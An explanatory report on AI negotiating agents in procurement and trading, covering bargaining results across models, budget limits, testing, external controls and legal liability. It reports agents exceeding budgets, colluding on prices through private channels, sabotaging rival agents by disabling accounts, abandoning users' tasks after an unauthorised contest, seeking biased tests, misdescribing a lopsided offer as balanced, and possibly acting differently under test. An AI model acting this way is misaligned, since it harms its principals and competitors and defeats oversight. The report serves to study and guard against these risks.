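Procurement is the main commercial use, because large companies have more small supplier contracts than their buyers have time to negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding. Accounts differ on how much authority these agents have. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic's Project Deal* (2026) describes the agent from Pactum, which supplies Walmart, as there to "assist" the negotiation, not lead it. Both may be right if, for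 example, an agent settles routine terms alone, within limits set by a human buyer, and only helps with the rest. Pactum started with simpler language software and adopted large language models later, so savings on its early contracts are a poor guide to how well current models bargain.

Salesforce says that negotiating non-disclosure agreements was 25 per cent quicker with AI agents in a pilot project, according to the Financial Times' *AI agents still need a human in the mix for legal tasks*. The figure doesn't show whether the terms were any better. When the company's agents can't answer a legal question immediately, they pass it to a Salesforce lawyer.

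The agents in Project Deal had more authority than this, since they closed deals without asking anyone. Anthropic added in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should work that way in the real world.

### What a larger share is worth

In Liang and Xu's contract game, a firm buying from a GPT-5.2 seller got 37.9 per cent of the surplus if it used GPT-5.2 and 54.3 per cent if it used Gemini-3-Pro. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 purchases a year with a surplus of $40 each, as in the earlier example of the desk. Switching to Gemini-3-Pro would then gain it

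(0.543 − 0.379) × $40 = $6.56 per deal, or $65,600 a year.

Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about $43,000 to $88,000. The calculation also assumes that every supplier uses GPT-5.2, that both models close every deal, and that shares from a supply contract also apply to buying desks. The last assumption is the weakest, because GPT-5.2 ranked above Gemini-3-Pro in PieArena's single-price case, which is closer to buying a desk. Switching might therefore lose money.

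Failed deals could also cancel the gain. The firm earns $21.72 per deal with the larger share and $15.16 with the smaller one, so it would be worse off if harder bargaining drove away more than about 30 per cent of its suppliers. The suppliers who stay would get $6.56 less per deal, and they may respond by opening with higher prices or buying a better model.

### Mismatched agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues measured how much money a weaker agent costs its user. They first had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself over electronics, cars and houses, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models. The comparison covers 39 sales that every pairing completed. The weaker models paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 as buyers and received 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less as sellers.

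The percentages for the sellers' loss come from the prices paid, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describe the loss as lost profit. The proportional loss of profit must be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. Expensive houses also dominate the result, because the average payment was about $1.4 million.

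When the other party was GPT-3.5, the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer, changing the average discount by 14.9 percentage points compared with only 2.6. This might be a reason to use the better model for selling, but the pattern may not hold for newer models, because the flagship models Liang and Xu tested differed almost as much as buyers as they did as sellers.

Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator of the nine, did so in 2.7 per cent, more often than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (0.4 per cent). In Stanford HAI's example, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. Current flagship models are more careful, and none of those Liang and Xu tested accepted a loss-making contract.

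Agents whose budget was at or above the retail price tended to accept the first price that fell within it, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget level than at the lowest. Part of this gap may be automatic, since an agent that obeys a low budget can complete deals only at low prices. Several older models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. It therefore seems unwise to set an agent's budget at the most its principal could pay and trust the agent to aim lower.

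### How much to tell each side

An agent usually needs to know something about its principal's limit, but the other side doesn't need to know it. *Who Should Know What?* tested what happens when each side learns more about the other. Each of the ten models it tested traded with copies of itself.

One test was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading one item. Every agent submitted one final price. A program then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stopped at the first pair that did not trade. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents realised when they knew only how the traders ranked, and when they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

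| Model | Rankings only (%) | Exact values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $50. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $75 and the seller might ask for $65, and they trade at $70. If both know both figures, the seller may ask for $85 and the buyer may bid $55, so they don't trade and the $40 surplus is lost. All ten models asked for more as sellers when they had exact information. In all six pairings of four of the models, exact information again reduced the gains from trade, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

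The auction is harsher than a real negotiation, where a buyer and supplier could try again after a near miss. In another test, where two agents swapped resources over several messages, exact information raised Claude Sonnet 5's realised gains from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8. With ten kinds of resource instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact information. Exact information seems to help when good deals are hard to find, but agents mostly use it to demand more when good deals are obvious.

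A mediator can use exact information without this drawback. The researchers also had a mediator look for the exchange with the largest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. With exact information, the results were close to the best possible, although agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with only the rankings. A company dividing computing time among its own departments could easily use such a mediator, but two competing firms would first have to find one they both trust.

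### Testing a model before using it

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* points out. A firm can't rely on a developer's general benchmarks to predict its own results, so it should run its own test with the prompt and the kinds of contract it will actually use. The evidence suggests five requirements:

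1. The model should play both roles, even if the firm mainly buys. Qwen3-Max was the best buyer among Liang and Xu's flagships and by far the worst seller.
2. It should face several opponents: a program with known limits, the models that suppliers are likely to use, a copy of itself, and an opponent that lies. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that source lied more, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85.
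3. Some negotiations should have no acceptable deal. If a model gets through 300 of these without breaking its limit, its true breach rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.
4. The test should use the language of the real negotiations, since copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed far more often in Korean than in English.
5. The firm should repeat the test whenever the model changes, with the same cases and the same scripted opponent. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the test caused a difference.

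The firm should score each model mainly by its average gain per attempt, counting a failed negotiation as zero, and should separately count how often the model breaks its limits. The more the results vary, the more negotiations the firm needs to compare models. In PieArena's hiring case, one side's share had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 10 points between two models takes about 115 negotiations per model, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 460. A firm with only 50 contracts a year may reasonably decide that small differences don't matter.

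Even a good test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The firm should therefore compare the test results with how the model behaves in the first real contracts. It should keep monitoring the model after that, because the supplier may change it without telling anyone.

Allocation needs somewhat different tests. A model that draws on a shared resource should be tested alongside other companies' models, and the test should include the last round, where Qwen3-235B caused many failures by skipping its payment. If a model divides goods among other people, the principal should choose the fairness rule, and an ordinary program can then calculate the division. Hosseini and Khanna found that some models were inconsistent at this step, making different choices when they picked from a list.

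The model can still interview people about what they want, but somebody should check that it understood them. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, writes that the Project Swap researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. Their own comparison with people's book rankings is one such test.

### Limits outside the model

A model can exceed a budget set in its prompt unless a program enforces the limit. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it had no information about the other side. A payment system that blocks any price outside the model's limit would stop all such deals, whatever the model's reason for accepting them.

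The same goes for minimum profit, quantity, contract length and the number of rounds. A cap on rounds matters because some of the weaker buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* kept asking for a lower price after the seller had given its final offer. Spending limits also have to cover the total across all copies of the agent, because 100 copies with a limit of $500 each can commit the firm to $50,000.

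The program should hold the true limit and give the model only a target price. The model then can't reveal the limit, even to an opponent that uses prompt injection, and a high limit can't lead it to settle early. But the model may reject an acceptable deal just above its target. To avoid this, the program could raise the target late in the negotiation, or pass such offers to a person.

A deal can meet a profit limit and still be poor. Users can't be expected to notice, since the people in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker model represented them. A program can compare each price with recent deals for similar goods and send unusual deals to a human buyer for review. Checking every deal by hand soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 deals at two minutes each would take 333 hours.

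Whoever reviews a deal should look at the terms rather than the agent's description of them. GPT-5.1 once called a counter-offer "more balanced" that raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent.

### Many parties with the same model

If one copy of a model has a bad habit as a buyer, the other copies have it too, whereas a firm's human buyers probably wouldn't share a colleague's bad habit. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and only 117 jobs were accepted.

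Firms that use the same model to negotiate would be predictable in the same way. A supplier who learns that a popular model usually settles halfway between the two opening prices can open higher with every customer who uses it. Thousands of firms would then overpay at once, and none could detect it by comparing prices with the others. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and information and won't all be Claude. Using two models for similar contracts would give a firm some protection and let it keep comparing their results, though it would have twice as much to test.

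Sellers can gain when their agents are alike. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

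Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The first plainly is, but identical prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price. The more important sign is a price that stays well above cost, so a firm whose agents set prices should monitor that margin. It should also block private messages between its agents and its competitors' agents. That wouldn't prevent agents from matching public prices, but it would remove the easiest way to fix prices.

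Agents with incompatible instructions can do more direct damage to each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An agent that competes for a shared resource therefore shouldn't be able to lock the others out.

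Each firm controls only its own agents, so no single firm can fix all these problems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts the risks and controls partly by who can act on them.

Unequal access is another problem that no firm can solve alone. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, a weak buyer's disadvantage of about 2 per cent comes to $20 on a $1,000 laptop. That is small for one purchase, but poorer households would pay it repeatedly if their free phone agents had to bargain with retailers' best models.

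### Whether an agent should press every advantage

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers push for a client while respecting a reasonable outcome. According to Colliander's summary, Anthropic had also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. The company was weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and how suspicious the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the work, and Anthropic declined to comment.

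One argument for pressing every advantage is that an agent that concedes out of fairness gives away something that belongs to its principal. In Project Swap, the researchers told half of the agents to look after everyone. Some of these agents knowingly accepted books that their people had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A customer who had never agreed to such a rule could fairly object to it. Human representatives have similar obligations to their clients, and Anthropic makes the comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price.

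This argument is most convincing when both sides have equally good representatives. If one side has a much weaker agent, hard bargaining mostly transfers money from people who don't know they are losing it. Unlike a single principal, a provider also has to consider both sides, because its customers will often negotiate with each other. Anything its model gains for one customer may come from another, and both lose when a deal fails because they pushed too hard.

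Project Swap suggests that agents lose little by showing restraint. Colliander reports that ruthless agents did better than cooperative ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku gained six times as much. If that holds for larger stakes, a ban on ruthless tactics would barely worsen principals' results, but it would also do little for people with weak agents.

Part of the disagreement disappears if fairness means honesty instead of generosity. A lawyer may keep a client's limit secret but may not lie about important facts, and an agent could follow the same rule. It would refuse to invent rival offers or use prompt injection, but would otherwise bargain as hard as its principal wants. It would need the principal's permission to make concessions purely for the other side's benefit. This seems the best default, partly because a user can understand it before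 signing anything.

A principal also has reason to want an agent that does not settle too easily. In some of the software conflicts, Mythos 5's agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in Rust had privately looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The agents resolved the conflict in an orderly way, but their users had not authorised them to hold the contest or to give up the task.

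Rules for agents don't cover the businesses those agents deal with. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) asks whether businesses will deal fairly with a customer who sends software. A car dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, so it could keep an independent shopping agent from seeing them. Kern's main interviewee has an interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells such agents, but even the best negotiating agent is of little use to a buyer if the dealer won't negotiate with it.

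### Who answers for a bad deal

Ordinary contract law applies when AI models transact on people's behalf, although few rules deal with such agents specifically and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A firm therefore can't escape a bad price just by showing that no person approved it.

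Cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions are harder. According to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, courts in most countries would have to ask whether the principal authorised the specific deal. It gives the example of a man whose agent bought a snowboard identical to his own. He had approved a general task but not that purchase.

The rules on human agents suggest how a court might reason, although a program isn't a legal person and the comparison may not hold everywhere. A principal who leads others to believe that an agent has authority is usually bound by what the agent agrees to, even if the agent broke a private instruction. In the iPhone example, the seller couldn't have known that the budget was $500, so the buyer would probably owe the $900. The buyer would have a better case if the seller had tricked the agent with prompt injection,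 since ordinary fraud rules might then apply.

The principal may still be able to recover the loss from someone else. Legal IT Insider lists the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider and the person who wrote the system prompt as parties who might bear the loss, but does not settle which of them would. A firm that deploys a model with its own prompt is both the deployer and the prompt writer. Its claim against the provider would depend largely on their contract, so it should read the provider's liability terms before giving the model any authority.

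*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that legal scholars are asking whether an agent owes its principal a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. It also offers a framework for evaluating loyalty as a matter of contract and observable behaviour. For now, this framework suits a firm's needs better than the fiduciary question does, because the firm can write the loyalty it expects into a contract and test for it without waiting for the courts.

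The firm can also limit its exposure by telling suppliers in writing what the agent may agree to and that a named employee must confirm any larger deal before it takes effect. A supplier who has read this can hardly claim to have relied on the agent's word alone. Putting the same limit in a system prompt gives much less protection, because the supplier never sees it.
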